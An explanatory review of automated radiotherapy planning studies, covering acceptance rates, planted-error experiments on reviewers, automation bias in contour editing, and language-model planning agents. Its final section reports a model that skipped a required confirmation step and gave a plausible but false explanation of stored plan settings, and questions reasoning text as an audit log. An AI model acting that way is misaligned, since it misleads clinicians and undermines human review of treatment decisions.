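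The Toronto prostate software went into routine use, and UroToday reports that oncologists chose a machine-learned plan for about 80% of more than 100 later patients. Their reluctance apparently faded as they got used to the plans, but it is unclear from the rate alone whether they had learned to recognise good plans or had stopped looking closely. According to UHN, the team needed six months to build the software and more than two years to get colleagues comfortable with it. McIntosh and Purdie, who worked on both studies, receive royalties from RaySearch Laboratories, which licensed the technology.

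The prostate software also cut the median time for the whole planning process from 118 hours to 47. According to UroToday, the planning work itself fell from about 60 minutes to 10. Nearly all of the 71 hours saved must therefore have been waiting time, which depends on how a clinic schedules its staff, so another hospital using the same software could save much less.

### When software also draws the target

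At Heidelberg, the software drew the contours and made the plan. Neugebauer and colleagues asked oncologists who had not drawn the conventional targets to review the automated and conventional versions for 22 consecutive patients. The software could not draw the bowel or the penile bulb, which might have revealed which plans were automated, so the team labelled these structures in a way that hid their source.

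| Overall rating | Conventional plans | Automated plans |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 17 | 12 |
| Acceptable | 4 | 7 |
| Unacceptable | 1 | 3 |

The reviewers accepted 95% of the conventional plans and 86% of the automated ones. They preferred the conventional plan for 11 patients and the automated plan for four, considered the two equivalent for six, and rejected both for one. With 22 patients, the true acceptance rate for automated plans could plausibly be between 65% and 97%. The preference for conventional plans is also uncertain, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time if reviewers had no preference.

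In all three rejected automated plans, the target overlapped a healthy organ, a situation the planning model had not been adapted to. The reviewers also rejected one conventional plan, for one of these same patients, because they wanted better protection for the organs.

The automated targets were consistently smaller than the conventional ones, with a median volume of 54.2 cubic centimetres compared with 68.3, and reviewers sometimes found them too short at the lower end. Yet reviewers rated target coverage "good" in all 22 automated plans and in only 19 conventional ones. They judged each plan against its own target, so a study that scored only coverage would have favoured the software for drawing smaller targets, which may have been its main fault.

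The smaller targets were not necessarily wrong. The oncologists had the MRI scans and, for five patients, a PET scan, while the software used only the planning CT. Doctors also disagree about where the prostate ends. A smaller target should make the rectum easier to spare, but reviewers rated rectal sparing "good" in 16 automated plans and 20 conventional ones. The planning model probably balanced the target against the rectum differently from the way Heidelberg's planners usually did.

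The automated time of 9 minutes and the conventional time of 87 minutes cover different work. The conventional time includes the oncologist's work on the contours, while the automated time covers only the script and excludes the bowel contours that someone had to draw by hand for eight patients.

Neugebauer and colleagues argue that the software does not need a near-perfect success rate, because a failed draft wastes little more than computing time. Staff can correct bad contours and run the software again, or make a conventional plan if only the dose is poor. This approach is sensible provided the oncologist recognises the failures, but a target drawn slightly too small is harder to notice than one that overlaps the rectum.

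### What a before-and-after comparison cannot separate

Studies with 22 or 61 patients provide little evidence about years of ordinary use. Stanford University has used a planning script for head-and-neck cancer since April 2020. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (Kovalchuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 patients from before that date with 500 from after it.

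The script starts once a physician has approved the contours. In under five minutes, it sets up the beams, the objectives and the extra structures that steer the optimisation, then pauses so the planner can check the setup and correct it if necessary. The second part of the script first plans for the target alone to help estimate the organ doses that the patient's anatomy allows. It then runs up to five rounds of optimisation, adjusting the objectives after each one, and finishes in 50 to 60 minutes. Staff found the pause especially useful for patients with unusual anatomy. A misplaced beam is easy to correct at that point, and catching it then avoids having to repeat the whole optimisation an hour later.

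Before the launch, five physicians reviewed an automated and a manual plan for each of ten earlier patients without knowing which was which. They rated the automated plans acceptable in 94% of 50 ratings and the manual plans in 86%. Most of the physicians preferred the automated plan for seven patients and the manual plan for two, and the plans tied for the remaining patient. Fifty ratings of ten patients provide much less information than ratings of 50 patients would, because one unusually poor plan can receive five rejections.

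The larger comparison found similar target coverage in both periods and lower average doses to many organs:

| Organ | Measure | 500 manual plans | 500 automated plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | Maximum | 29.8 Gy | 26.2 Gy |
| Spinal cord | Maximum | 30.8 Gy | 28.7 Gy |
| Parotid on the tumour side | Mean | 34.0 Gy | 30.0 Gy |
| Parotid on the far side | Mean | 19.6 Gy | 18.2 Gy |
| Submandibular gland on the far side | Mean | 38.9 Gy | 34.7 Gy |
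| Mouth | Mean | 31.5 Gy | 29.0 Gy |
| Larynx | Mean | 32.2 Gy | 30.3 Gy |
| Pharynx | Mean | 37.7 Gy | 36.7 Gy |
| Oesophagus | Mean | 15.9 Gy | 16.7 Gy |

The differences for the pharynx and oesophagus could be due to chance. The other differences are too large for that, but something other than the script could still have caused them.

The two groups contained different patients. The share with oropharyngeal cancer fell from 35% to 28%, while the share with cancer of the major salivary glands rose from 8% to 11%. The overall mix of tumour sites did not differ significantly, but even a chance difference affects the average dose. Doses to the parotid on the tumour side varied between patients with a standard deviation of about 17 Gy, so a modest change in the patient mix could account for part of a 4 Gy difference.

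How the team selected plans may also have affected the results. The later group includes only patients with automated plans, and the script works poorly for some patients, such as those who have had radiotherapy before. If planners made those patients' plans by hand, the later group would have fewer of the hardest cases than the earlier group.

Over six years, oncologists may also draw targets differently or set stricter limits, and planners gain experience. Planners could adjust the script's plans before approval, and the database holds only the final versions. The comparison therefore measures the results of a department using the script, including whatever its staff did to improve them.

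Differences in equipment can also bias these comparisons. *A retrospective study of automatic progressive optimization for lung cancer radiotherapy plans* found better results with an automated method than with earlier manual plans, but notes that differences in planning systems and treatment machines may explain part of the advantage. The ECHO comparison for tumours near the spine had a similar weakness.

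The ten patients from before the launch each had both kinds of plan on the same scan and contours, so changes in the patient mix can't explain the differences between their plans. The automated plans lowered the mean dose to the parotid on the tumour side by 4.8 Gy, compared with 3.9 Gy in the large comparison, and the maximum dose to the spinal cord by 2.9 Gy, compared with 2.1 Gy. This agreement makes it likely that the script lowered organ doses at Stanford, though the exact size of the reduction is unknown. Kovalchuk and colleagues caution against reading the two groups of 500 as a direct comparison.

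### Randomised trials and ARCHERY

Researchers can compare doses by making an automated and a manual plan for the same patient. The patient can receive only one of them, so to compare side effects or survival, researchers have to assign patients at random to automated or manual planning and then follow them.

*Conventional vs machine learning–based treatment planning in prostate brachytherapy* (Nicolae, Semple and colleagues, 2020) reports a small trial in prostate brachytherapy, the implantation of radioactive seeds. The trial tested whether the dose 30 days after implantation was no worse with machine-learned plans than with conventional ones. The dose measured at 30 days is closer to what the patient receives than the planned dose, because seeds do not always end up exactly where planned. The trial's registration, *Machine-learning Optimization for Prostate Brachytherapy Planning* (2017),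 specified that physicians would review and modify the plans before implantation without knowing their source.

*A Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brachytherapy* describes a trial in which physicians modified similar shares of automated and manual plans. Planning took 2.4 minutes on average with the software and 43 minutes by hand, although the manual times varied greatly. According to the review, the trial's weaknesses were that it included only 41 patients and did not report differences in dose-volume histograms. A trial of that size could not have detected a moderate difference in side effects.

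ARCHERY is far larger but not randomised. It applied the Radiation Planning Assistant, the tool for clinics in low- and middle-income countries, to more than 1,000 patients in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia. HospiMedica's *AI Tool Automates Radiotherapy Planning for Cervical and Prostate Cancer* (2026) reports that the plans reached a high standard in more than 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cases. Results for head-and-neck cancer were not yet available.

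Under the *ARCHERY* study protocol, every patient received the ordinary plan, and the local hospitals did not see the results of the automated one. This protects patients and keeps the software from influencing the local planners. It also makes the study resemble the first phase in Toronto, when the choice of plan did not affect treatment. The ISRCTN trial registry lists acceptability of the automated plan as the main outcome and states that there will be no follow-up, since no patient receives the automated treatment. ARCHERY can therefore show how widely the software works, which the single-hospital studies cannot, but not how often oncologists in the participating hospitals would use its plans.

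### How much "clinically acceptable" means

Most of these studies mainly measure acceptability, but they define it differently. The Heidelberg study counted a plan as acceptable if the reviewer would approve it despite preferring minor changes. Tsang and colleagues asked only whether a plan was safe and suitable for treatment. *Knowledge-based planning for fully automated radiation therapy* reports that physicians found 88% of plans across ten types of treatment "acceptable as is". In the brachytherapy review, the 90% of one system's plans counted as acceptable includes 60% that needed minor modifications and 30% that needed major ones, so it is a much weaker result than the 88%.

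In some studies, no physician judges the plans. Zhai, Wang and Hu (2025), in *Implementation of intelligent All‐in‐one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy*, report that 81.2% of 117 fully automated plans met clinical requirements. They compared each plan's maximum dose and target coverage with those of the plan used in the clinic, which was itself an automated plan that staff had reviewed and edited. A plan failed if its difference was a statistical outlier among the 117, so if every automated plan had exceeded its clinical plan's maximum dose by the same amount, none would have failed on that measure. The method also did not test plans against the study's own organ dose limits. For patients treated with 25 Gy in five fractions, the stated limit for the mean bladder dose was 12 Gy, but the automated plans averaged 14.0 Gy and the clinical plans 14.2 Gy.

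Physicians disagree even when they use the same scale. Baroudi and colleagues cite a study in which three physicians each chose between two head-and-neck plans for 20 patients. All three agreed only half the time, compared with the quarter expected by chance. In another study they cite, on nasopharyngeal cancer, choices varied more for the same physician over time than between physicians. Physicians often judge a plan by visual features, such as how steeply the dose falls away from the target, so familiarity can influence their judgement even when they don't know who made the plan.

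Disagreement among physicians also limits how high any acceptance rate can go. Kovalchuk and colleagues describe an earlier test of the Radiation Planning Assistant in which 14 head-and-neck specialists rated 88% of the automated plans usable, but only 78% of the manual plans that other physicians had approved and used. Without the manual figure, a reader might conclude that about one automated plan in eight was defective, so a study that reports an acceptance rate only for automated plans is hard to interpret.

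A yes-or-no rating can also be too lenient, because it doesn't show how much an acceptable plan could be improved. Baroudi and colleagues cite a model-based estimate that about 43% of patients in the prostate trial RTOG-0126 had more than 5% avoidable extra risk of moderate or worse rectal complications, even though physicians had approved their plans.

Ratings of supposedly unedited plans can also mislead if people checked or edited the plans first. Physician's Weekly reports that an international challenge in fully automated prostate planning barred participants from checking or editing their results by hand, but 69% said they had reviewed them before submission. Such caution would be welcome in a clinic, but in a test it may make the software look more reliable than it is.

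None of these studies shows that patients did better with automated plans. The Stanford study collected no data on side effects, and after the British proton trial, researchers can't assume that lower organ doses bring a benefit patients notice. Under the 2021 Dutch formula for dry mouth, Stanford's reduction in the far parotid dose from 19.6 to 18.2 Gy would lower the predicted risk from 38.0% to 36.3%. A randomised trial would need about 12,700 patients in each group to detect such a small difference reliably, which is a major reason researchers measure dose instead.

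Doses to several organs improved at once at Stanford, so the total benefit could be larger than this one figure, and patients' own reports might show it sooner. Baroudi and colleagues describe a study by Fried and colleagues that compared patients with oropharyngeal cancer before and after planners began using predicted organ doses as a guide. Both doses and patient-reported outcomes were better after the change. Because this study also compared two periods, other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

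## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

Acceptance rates alone do not show how closely doctors check plans. Researchers can test this by inserting deliberate errors into plans and counting how many reviewers notice.

### Faulty plans made by people

Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, tested chart rounds, the regular meetings at which colleagues review each other's treatment plans. Over nine weeks, they covertly added 20 plans with planted errors to one department's weekly rounds. The physicians caught 11 of the 20 plans (55%). With so few plans, the true rate could plausibly be from 34% to 74%.

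The meetings were hurried, with physicians reviewing about 48 cases an hour, or one every 75 seconds, according to *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review*, an editorial on the experiment by Chera, Potters and Marks (2020). *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions* gives the usual average as about 2.7 minutes per plan, or 7 minutes if the case needs discussion. Physicians caught 75% of the faulty plans shown in the first half hour of a meeting and 25% of those shown in the last. Some people left early for other duties, and residents may have been reluctant to contradict senior colleagues.

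The 55% detection rate could be too low because most of the errors were in palliative cases, which physicians may check less carefully. These cases were chosen so that no living patient could receive a faulty plan. The rate could also be too high because word of the experiment spread. Detection rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the last four, which fits 3 of 9 plans and then 8 of 11. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 17% of the time. If the rise was real, the 33% is closer to what the department caught when nobody expected a test.

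Supporters of peer review often point to how many plans it changes. *Optimizing peer review rounds in radiation oncology* (Zhang, Bayley and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which peer review changed more than a quarter of plans. That is a good reason to keep holding the meetings, but a count of changes excludes the errors reviewers missed and includes changes that reflect a colleague's preference rather than an error.

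Medical physicists did somewhat better in a simulated plan review. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness*, took 17 frequent and severe errors from incident records and put them into six mock charts. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would before a real treatment, and they caught the errors in 67% of 113 chances to do so. The rate depended heavily on the error:

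| Planted error | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre in the reference image | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescription | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality assurance | 85% | 58–96% |
| Isocentre wrongly located in the planning system | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

The result for the wrong scan looks worse than the evidence justifies. An interval that wide implies only six reviews, and physicists who catch this error a third of the time could still miss it in all six. Even so, physicists caught the dose mismatch far more often. A plausible reason is that they can find a dose mismatch by comparing two numbers. When someone has planned on the wrong scan, the contours, beams and dose all agree with that scan, so the physicist has to find out from another source which scan the oncologist meant to use.

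### How a plan can meet its goals on the wrong target

Automated planning makes this kind of internally consistent error easier to make. In the Radiation Planning Assistant, for example, the whole plan depends on the margins the user types in.

Suppose the prostate is a sphere of 50 cubic centimetres. A 6 mm margin all round gives a PTV of about 101 cubic centimetres, while a 3 mm margin gives one of about 72. If the user types 3 instead of 6, the target loses an outer shell of about 28 cubic centimetres, and the optimisation has no objective for covering it. Any rectum or bladder inside the shell now counts only as tissue to spare, so the optimiser lowers the dose there if it can. The planning system then draws the dose-volume histogram for the smaller target, and the curve meets every goal.

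Dose falls gradually outside a target, so the missing shell still receives some radiation, but too little. When Court and colleagues measured their plans with 3 mm margins against the correct targets, coverage fell slightly short for the prostate and further short for the pelvic lymph nodes. The nodes' median D98% was 44.9 Gy on the target used for planning, just above the required 44.65 Gy, but 41.8 Gy on the correct one. For the seminal vesicles, the median D98% fell from 46.2 Gy to 43.6 Gy.

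A reviewer who compares the histogram with the planning directive will therefore pass such a plan. To find the error, the reviewer has to measure the distance between two outlines.

Court and colleagues tested whether physicists catch wrong entries when they review plans. They used the software to plan treatment for 20 past prostate patients, half of whom had difficult anatomy that gave the reviewers other problems to find. Five of the plans contained wrong entries. One had both a wrong dose (66 Gy instead of 60 Gy) and a wrong margin, one had only the wrong dose, and three had only the wrong margin. Five physicists from the same institution, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed every plan. The team gave them the directive but not the request form or the user guide, because it assumed that busy reviewers often do not read those two documents.

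The paper reports that the physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions, but its counts give 7 of 10, or 70%. Four of the five physicists caught the wrong dose in the first ten plans, and three caught a wrong dose in the second ten. The text mentions two wrong prescriptions in the second ten, but the list of cases contains only one. With only ten chances to catch an error, 70% and 80% differ by a single review, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. None of the physicists called a correct prescription wrong.

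The results for margins were much worse. Two physicists did not comment on the margins of any plan and so missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but they also flagged many correct margins. Their specificity, meaning the share of correct cases that a reviewer passes as correct, was 13%, 31% and 63%. With 16 correct cases each, these percentages work out as follows:

| Physicist's specificity | Wrong margins flagged | Correct margins flagged | Chance of including all four errors by picking as many plans at random |
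|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 63% |
| 31% | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 28% |
| 63% | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 4% |

The physicist with 13% specificity flagged 18 of the 20 plans, and anyone who flags that many will probably include the plans with wrong margins by chance. Only the physicist with 63% specificity gave good evidence that they could tell a wrong margin from a right one. Experience made no visible difference to who found the errors.

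The margins were difficult to measure. Two of the physicists used the planning system's measuring tool, which works poorly on small, curved, three-dimensional structures. The third had the planning system redraw the margin and compared the results. But a different system had drawn the original margins, and systems expand the same outline slightly differently. Court and colleagues think it reasonable to expect agreement to within a millimetre. At the back of the prostate, the margin was 3 mm instead of the correct 4 mm, so the error there was about as large as the difference between two systems that are working properly.

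Extra cues about margins did not help. In the second ten plans, each target's name indicated whether its margin was standard, but the physicists apparently paid no attention, perhaps because they did not expect to find that information in a name. The team then added a reference outline 5 mm outside each CTV to the first ten plans and asked for another review, but specificity did not improve. However, one physicist who had never mentioned margins began to flag them after learning that they were an issue.

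### Checklists and clearer forms

The same research group had already tested earlier steps in the Radiation Planning Assistant. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023), Nealon, Douglas and colleagues told participants that they were evaluating how easy the software was to use, and did not mention that some cases contained errors.

Four resident oncologists compared ten request forms with the patients' prescriptions. All four caught a wrong dose, but two missed an error on a form that listed the wrong lymph node regions in the neck. The form packed the regions for three targets into a dense list, and all four residents raised concerns about its layout. The team then separated the left-side regions from the right-side ones, and five new residents all caught both errors. With only nine residents, the improvement could be due to chance, but the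 first group's concerns make the layout a plausible cause.

Five radiation therapists checked 15 CT scans, three of which had errors such as a field of view that cut off part of the body. Four therapists caught all three. The fifth pointed out every error aloud, was distracted, and approved the scans anyway. In the paper's table, this therapist scored 33%, which makes the group's average 87%, although the abstract reports 83%. Because this therapist had seen and understood the problems, neither training nor a better display would have helped. The approval step already included six yes-or-no questions, and a "no" to any of them would have kept the scan out of planning.

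Physicists had the most trouble. They had to upload a set of contours, match the structure names and approve the result. The team had deleted ten slices from a cervical cancer target, leaving visible gaps. In the final version of the test, no physicist noticed the gaps, and the record would have shown an ordinary approval. They saw the upload as a way to move the case along rather than as a check. Several also said that contouring was not part of their job and that they were uncomfortable questioning the physician's judgement.

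People who missed errors were often confident. The distracted therapist and one of the residents who missed the lymph node error both rated themselves 5 out of 5 for doing the task correctly.

A checklist can direct reviewers' attention to things they would otherwise skip. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), eight experienced physicists each reviewed ten automated plans, five of which contained errors. They found 27 of 40 errors (68%). Two weeks later, they reviewed ten different plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 of 40 (88%). Since everyone used the checklist in the second round, some of the improvement may have come from practice with the software's reports.

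Most of the physicists found 90 items too many, so the team cut the list to 18 and tested it on 14 physics residents, randomly assigned to work with or without it. Those without the list found 21 of 40 errors (53%), and those with it found 21 of 30 (70%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The comparison may also overstate the checklist's benefit. The groups were uneven because some residents dropped out of the checklist group, and those who stayed may have been more diligent. The paper also gives an average of 2.9 errors found per resident without the list, which would mean 23 errors rather than 21 and a smaller difference between the groups.

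The results for individual errors are more informative than the totals. Physicists caught a badly scaled dose 25% of the time without the checklist and 75% with it. Checking whether a dose is too high or too low requires no new skills, so the reminder was probably enough. For a target that did not cover the prescribed regions, detection rose from 50% to 100% among physicists, but only from 0% to 17% (one resident in six) among residents. The residents knew from the checklist to look at the target, but most could not recognise from the scan which lymph node regions it should have included.

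### How a draft contour affects its reviewer

In all these tests, a reviewer either flagged an error or missed it. When software drafts a contour, the reviewer can also notice an error and correct only part of it. Researchers often describe this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured the effect at University Hospital Essen. They used pairs of scans of bladder cancer patients, one from the start of a treatment session and one from later in the same session. The bladder changes shape between scans, so software has to carry the target's outline over to the second one. The team used two programs, both guided by AI-drawn outlines of the bladder and rectum, and picked 13 pieces of outline where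 the programs disagreed by more than 5 mm. All 13 lay near landmarks such as bone, which let the team establish where the outline should have been.

Thirteen physicians then corrected both drafts in separate sessions, with the original scan and outline beside them and without knowing which program had made which draft. This gave 169 comparisons in which the same physician corrected two drafts of the same piece of outline. If the corrections had erased the influence of the draft, the draft that started out worse would have ended up worse about half the time. It ended up worse in 151 comparisons, or 89%.

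The physicians made the larger change to the worse draft in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but on average they removed only about 30% of the error. An outline that began 10 mm from the right place therefore ended about 7 mm from it. Across individual physicians, the remaining error would have ranged from 4.3 mm to the full 10 mm. Of a 10 mm error, physicians with more than two years of contouring experience left a little over 1 mm less than the others.

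Guberina and colleagues merged the physicians' 13 corrected versions of each draft into a consensus outline, which still kept about 62% of the draft's error. Merging helped little because the physicians had all started from the same wrong line and moved it only part of the way to the correct one, so their remaining errors were on the same side and did not average out.

The 169 comparisons are weaker evidence than they might appear, because they come from 13 pieces of outline at one hospital, and one program made the worse draft for 11 of them. The team also chose places with unusually large errors. But the physicians again removed only about a quarter of the difference between the drafts on the rest of the outline, where the two programs typically differed by less than 2 mm. The choice of places therefore seems unlikely to have created the effect, although the size of the effect could differ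 elsewhere in the body.

*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) compared contours drawn by hand with corrected AI drafts. Two oncologists, each with more than ten years of experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs, then corrected AI drafts for the same patients two months later. The study measured the overlap between two contours with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical contours.

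With the AI drafts, the two oncologists agreed with each other much more, and the overlap between their targets rose from 0.78 to 0.89. But when the team compared the targets with a reference that a panel of three experts had drawn, the edited drafts were less accurate than the manual contours:

| Prostate target | Overlap with the expert reference |
|---|---|
| AI draft, unedited | 0.74 |
| First oncologist, by hand | 0.85 |
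| First oncologist, editing the draft | 0.81 |
| Second oncologist, by hand | 0.83 |
| Second oncologist, editing the draft | 0.80 |

Each oncologist's edits moved the draft about two thirds of the way to that oncologist's own manual standard. The differences are small and come from two people and one program, but they show why agreement between doctors is a poor measure of quality when both have started from the same draft. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, a systematic review, includes a similar prostate study that compared two oncologists without any reference contour, so their agreement could reflect either shared accuracy or shared error. The same caution applies to the English departments where first reviewers made at most minor edits to about 80% of AI contour sets, because reviewers who correct too little would also edit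 lightly.

For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clear edges on CT, the edited drafts overlapped with the reference about as well as the manual contours did, or slightly better. Reviewers seem to leave errors in the draft uncorrected mainly where the edge is hard to see.

Arjmandi and colleagues offer another explanation for the light editing. The oncologists may have decided that a draft was good enough and that moving a contour another two millimetres would not change the treatment. That would be a clinical judgement rather than a bias. The contours alone do not show which explanation is right, and the team suggests interviewing doctors after they finish editing.

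Arjmandi and colleagues provide only weak support for the "good enough" view. They found that new plans made for each set of contours all met the hospital's dose criteria, but they judged each plan against the contours used to make it. The Houston plans with 3 mm margins also met their goals when judged that way. A better test would be to make the plan on the edited contours and then measure its dose on the expert reference.

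### Why detection rates in tests may not match the clinic

Planted errors are far more common in most of these experiments than real errors are in a clinic. Half of the plans in the checklist study contained an error, as did a quarter of those in Court and colleagues' study. The share in the chart rounds was lower, perhaps one in twenty. AAPM's *Simulated error training for the physics plan and chart review* (2024) notes that in ordinary work a physicist may check several plans before coming across a significant problem. Reviewers who find an error in every second plan have good reason to keep looking, so the detection rates from such tests may be too high.

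In other ways, the tests may understate how many errors reviewers catch in practice. No patient is at risk from a mock chart, so a reviewer may take less care. Court and colleagues' physicists also had no request form, where they could have read the margin directly. And a real plan goes through several checks. The checklist paper cites an estimate by Ford and colleagues that physics review alone catches 63% of errors, but 97% are caught when it is combined with checks by physicians and therapists and a measurement of the delivered beam. The combined figure can be that high only if the checks catch different errors, and a wrong margin could pass several of them if every later document agrees with it.

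False alarms are also a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose one plan in 100 has a wrong margin, and the best of the three Houston physicists who checked margins reviews all 100. At the rates in the experiment, this physicist would flag the faulty plan and about 37 correct ones. Someone would have to investigate about 38 plans to fix one, and colleagues would probably soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

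The percentages are rough because there were so few reviewers and errors. They are better evidence of which errors are hard to catch than of how many reach patients.

### Remedies for different failures

Reviewers in these experiments failed in three ways: they did not look, they looked but could not tell there was an error, or they saw the error but corrected too little of it. A remedy for one kind of failure may not help with another.

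Where reviewers do not look, the clinic has to make the check somebody's explicit job and leave enough time for it. A short checklist can assign the job. To leave enough time, Talcott and colleagues suggest shorter chart rounds. Chera and colleagues also suggest holding them earlier, after contouring but before planning, so that corrections do not require redoing the plan. At the University of North Carolina, where two of them work, more than 20 people meet daily and review four to ten cases in 15 to 30 minutes. At Northwell Health, where the third works, early review led to changes in 28% of nearly 12,000 cases. Nobody planted errors in those cases, so it is unknown how many problems the early meetings missed.

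Talcott and colleagues also propose routinely inserting faulty plans into rounds. Reviewers would then have a reason to stay alert, and the department would learn its own detection rate. The department would need a dependable way to withdraw each faulty plan before treatment.

If a reviewer cannot tell a right margin from a wrong one, preventing the error or making it easier to see, as the redesigned request form did, will help more than asking for closer attention. Participants in Court and colleagues' study ranked possible remedies, putting default margins for each institution first, so that users rarely have to type a number. They put an alert when a user changes the default second, followed by checklists, automated verification and better training, with warnings in the user guide last. This order is the participants' opinion and nobody has yet tested it, but the low place of the user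 guide fits the finding that only 29% of the residents in the checklist study said they had gone through all the training material. The developers are adding the defaults and the alert to the software.

Practice can help reviewers catch errors that are visible to a trained eye. AAPM's *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review* offers mock charts with embedded errors based on the TG-275 risk assessment. In *Intentional creation of suboptimal, realistic dose distributions*, Gay, Gronberg and colleagues developed a way to add flaws of a chosen size and location to a dose distribution, so that residents can study poor plans without waiting to encounter one in practice. Experienced clinicians found the results realistic. Such training might have helped the residents who could not recognise a wrong target, but it is unlikely to teach anyone to distinguish a 3 mm margin from a 4 mm one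 by eye.

Partial correction is the hardest of these failures to fix by adding people, because a second doctor who edits the same draft will probably keep part of the same error. One option is for the oncologist to draw the target by hand and use AI drafts only for organs with clear edges. In Arjmandi and colleagues' study, this would have given the more accurate contour for nearly every structure. However, drawing by hand takes the oncologist longer, and the contours vary more between doctors.

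The other option is to accept some remaining error and widen the margin to cover it. Guberina and colleagues calculated the dose to the small pieces of bladder target that were still outside the consensus outline. They counted a piece as underdosed if its effective dose, a measure that gives great weight to cold spots, was below 95% of the prescription. Three of the 13 pieces (23%) were underdosed with a 3 mm margin, two (15%) with 5 mm and one (8%) with 7 mm. These numbers are too small to determine the right margin precisely. A wider margin also irradiates more healthy tissue around the bladder, which redrawing the target at each session is meant to avoid.

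## Tests and logs of planning agents built on language models

The reviewers in these experiments judged finished plans and contours. A planning agent built on a language model also decides which objective to change next, when a plan is good enough and whether a request can be met. It usually writes out reasons for these decisions, and some developers offer that text as a record for auditors.

A language model is software that has learned from large amounts of text to write a reply to a prompt. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (2025), Yang, Wu and colleagues connected the language model GPT-4.1 to Eclipse at Duke University. In each round, the agent reads the doses, the current objectives and the size of each penalty from Eclipse. A separate tool calculates how far each dose is from its goal. The model receives these figures and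 the history of earlier rounds, writes out its reasoning and proposes new objectives. Eclipse then runs the optimisation, and the next round starts from the new dose.

In one head-and-neck case, the agent tightened the objective for the lower jaw to 58 Gy, below the limit of 70 Gy. The dose stayed at about 70 Gy while the penalty grew, so the agent relaxed the objective to protect the target. Planners normally set objectives below the limit, because a squared penalty has little effect on a dose just above its threshold. GPT-4.1 needed guidance of this kind about how the optimiser behaves. In 20 patients, the maximum dose to the spinal cord and a 5 mm margin averaged 44.5 Gy with the guidance and 48.9 Gy without it, compared with 44.9 Gy in the plans used to treat the patients.

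### SAGE and its written deliberation

Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues (2025), in *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning*, tested an agent called SAGE on 41 past patients at Henry Ford Health in Detroit. Each had been treated for a brain metastasis with stereotactic radiosurgery, a precisely aimed high dose in a single fraction. The prescription was 18 Gy. SAGE revises the objectives in Eclipse up to ten times and stops as soon as a plan meets every clinical goal. If no plan does, it keeps the best one. A medical physicist then accepts the plan or returns it with a standard request to fit the high dose more tightly around the target.

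The team ran SAGE with two language models. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and Llama 3.1-70B answers more directly. With QwQ, median target coverage was 96.8%, compared with 96.5% in the plans used for treatment, and none of the four main dose measures differed significantly. The team calls the plans equivalent, which is too strong because it had not defined how large a difference would matter. The right cochlea received significantly less dose with SAGE but the left did not, and the team could not explain why.

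The team also searched the models' text for signs of deliberation. A script matched phrases that could indicate a constraint check before a change, such as "would exceed", or a trade-off between goals, such as "balance" or "at the cost of". It found 457 constraint checks and 609 trade-offs in QwQ's text, compared with 0 and 7 in Llama's. The paper reports a manual check of a random 10% of the matches, but not how many were right. A model that writes long intermediate text will also produce more matches than one that answers directly, whether or not the text affects the plan.

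The software could not read 25 of QwQ's replies, compared with 122 of Llama's, but QwQ took about three times as long per plan.

Nusrat and colleagues conclude that the "optimization traces serve as auditable logs", which planners could review and investigators could examine after an adverse outcome.

### An agent that has to ask first

A physicist reviews a SAGE plan after the agent has finished. Wang, Xiao and Chang (2026), in *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy*, instead describe an agent that must ask the user to confirm each change it proposes. Another program first makes five plans for the patient. The physician can then ask for a change to one of them, such as a lower dose to the left parotid with the same target coverage. The agent compares that plan with the other four, picks one of those as a guide and lists the exact commands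 it proposes to run.

The request for confirmation depends on the model following its instructions. In the paper's example, the unmodified model, Qwen3-14B, listed its commands without a request for confirmation. It also generated the explanation that an earlier plan had reduced the dose to the left optic nerve to 30 Gy by doubling the weight on that objective to 2. In the stored settings, however, the weight was 1 and the dose limit was much stricter (26.46 Gy instead of 54 Gy). The explanation was plausible, so a physician would have had to look up the settings to see that it was false.

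After training on 42 worked examples, the model prompted for confirmation and retrieved the right settings, but its reasoning still had gaps. Its output described the earlier plan as sparing the parotid at the expense of target coverage, then gave this as the reason for recommending that plan's parotid objectives.

Users also confirm commands before anyone knows the resulting dose. One command changed the optic nerve's limit to 48.492 Gy and its weight to 1.5, and even an expert would struggle to predict the effect. It would be safer if the software itself blocked every command until the user approved it, and required a second approval once the new dose was available.

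### OpenGray and requests with known answers

A finished plan that misses a goal does not show whether the agent planned badly or the request was impossible. Nusrat and Thind designed OpenGray around requests for which they knew the right decision in advance. Each of the 30 head-and-neck patients in the test had up to six tasks:

- **Routine planning:** the usual goals apply, and the system should submit a plan.
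- **Conflicting note:** a physician's note contradicts a formal goal, and the system should point this out.
- **Missing structure:** a mandatory goal refers to the left optic nerve, which has no contour. The system should escalate, meaning stop and refer the case to a person.
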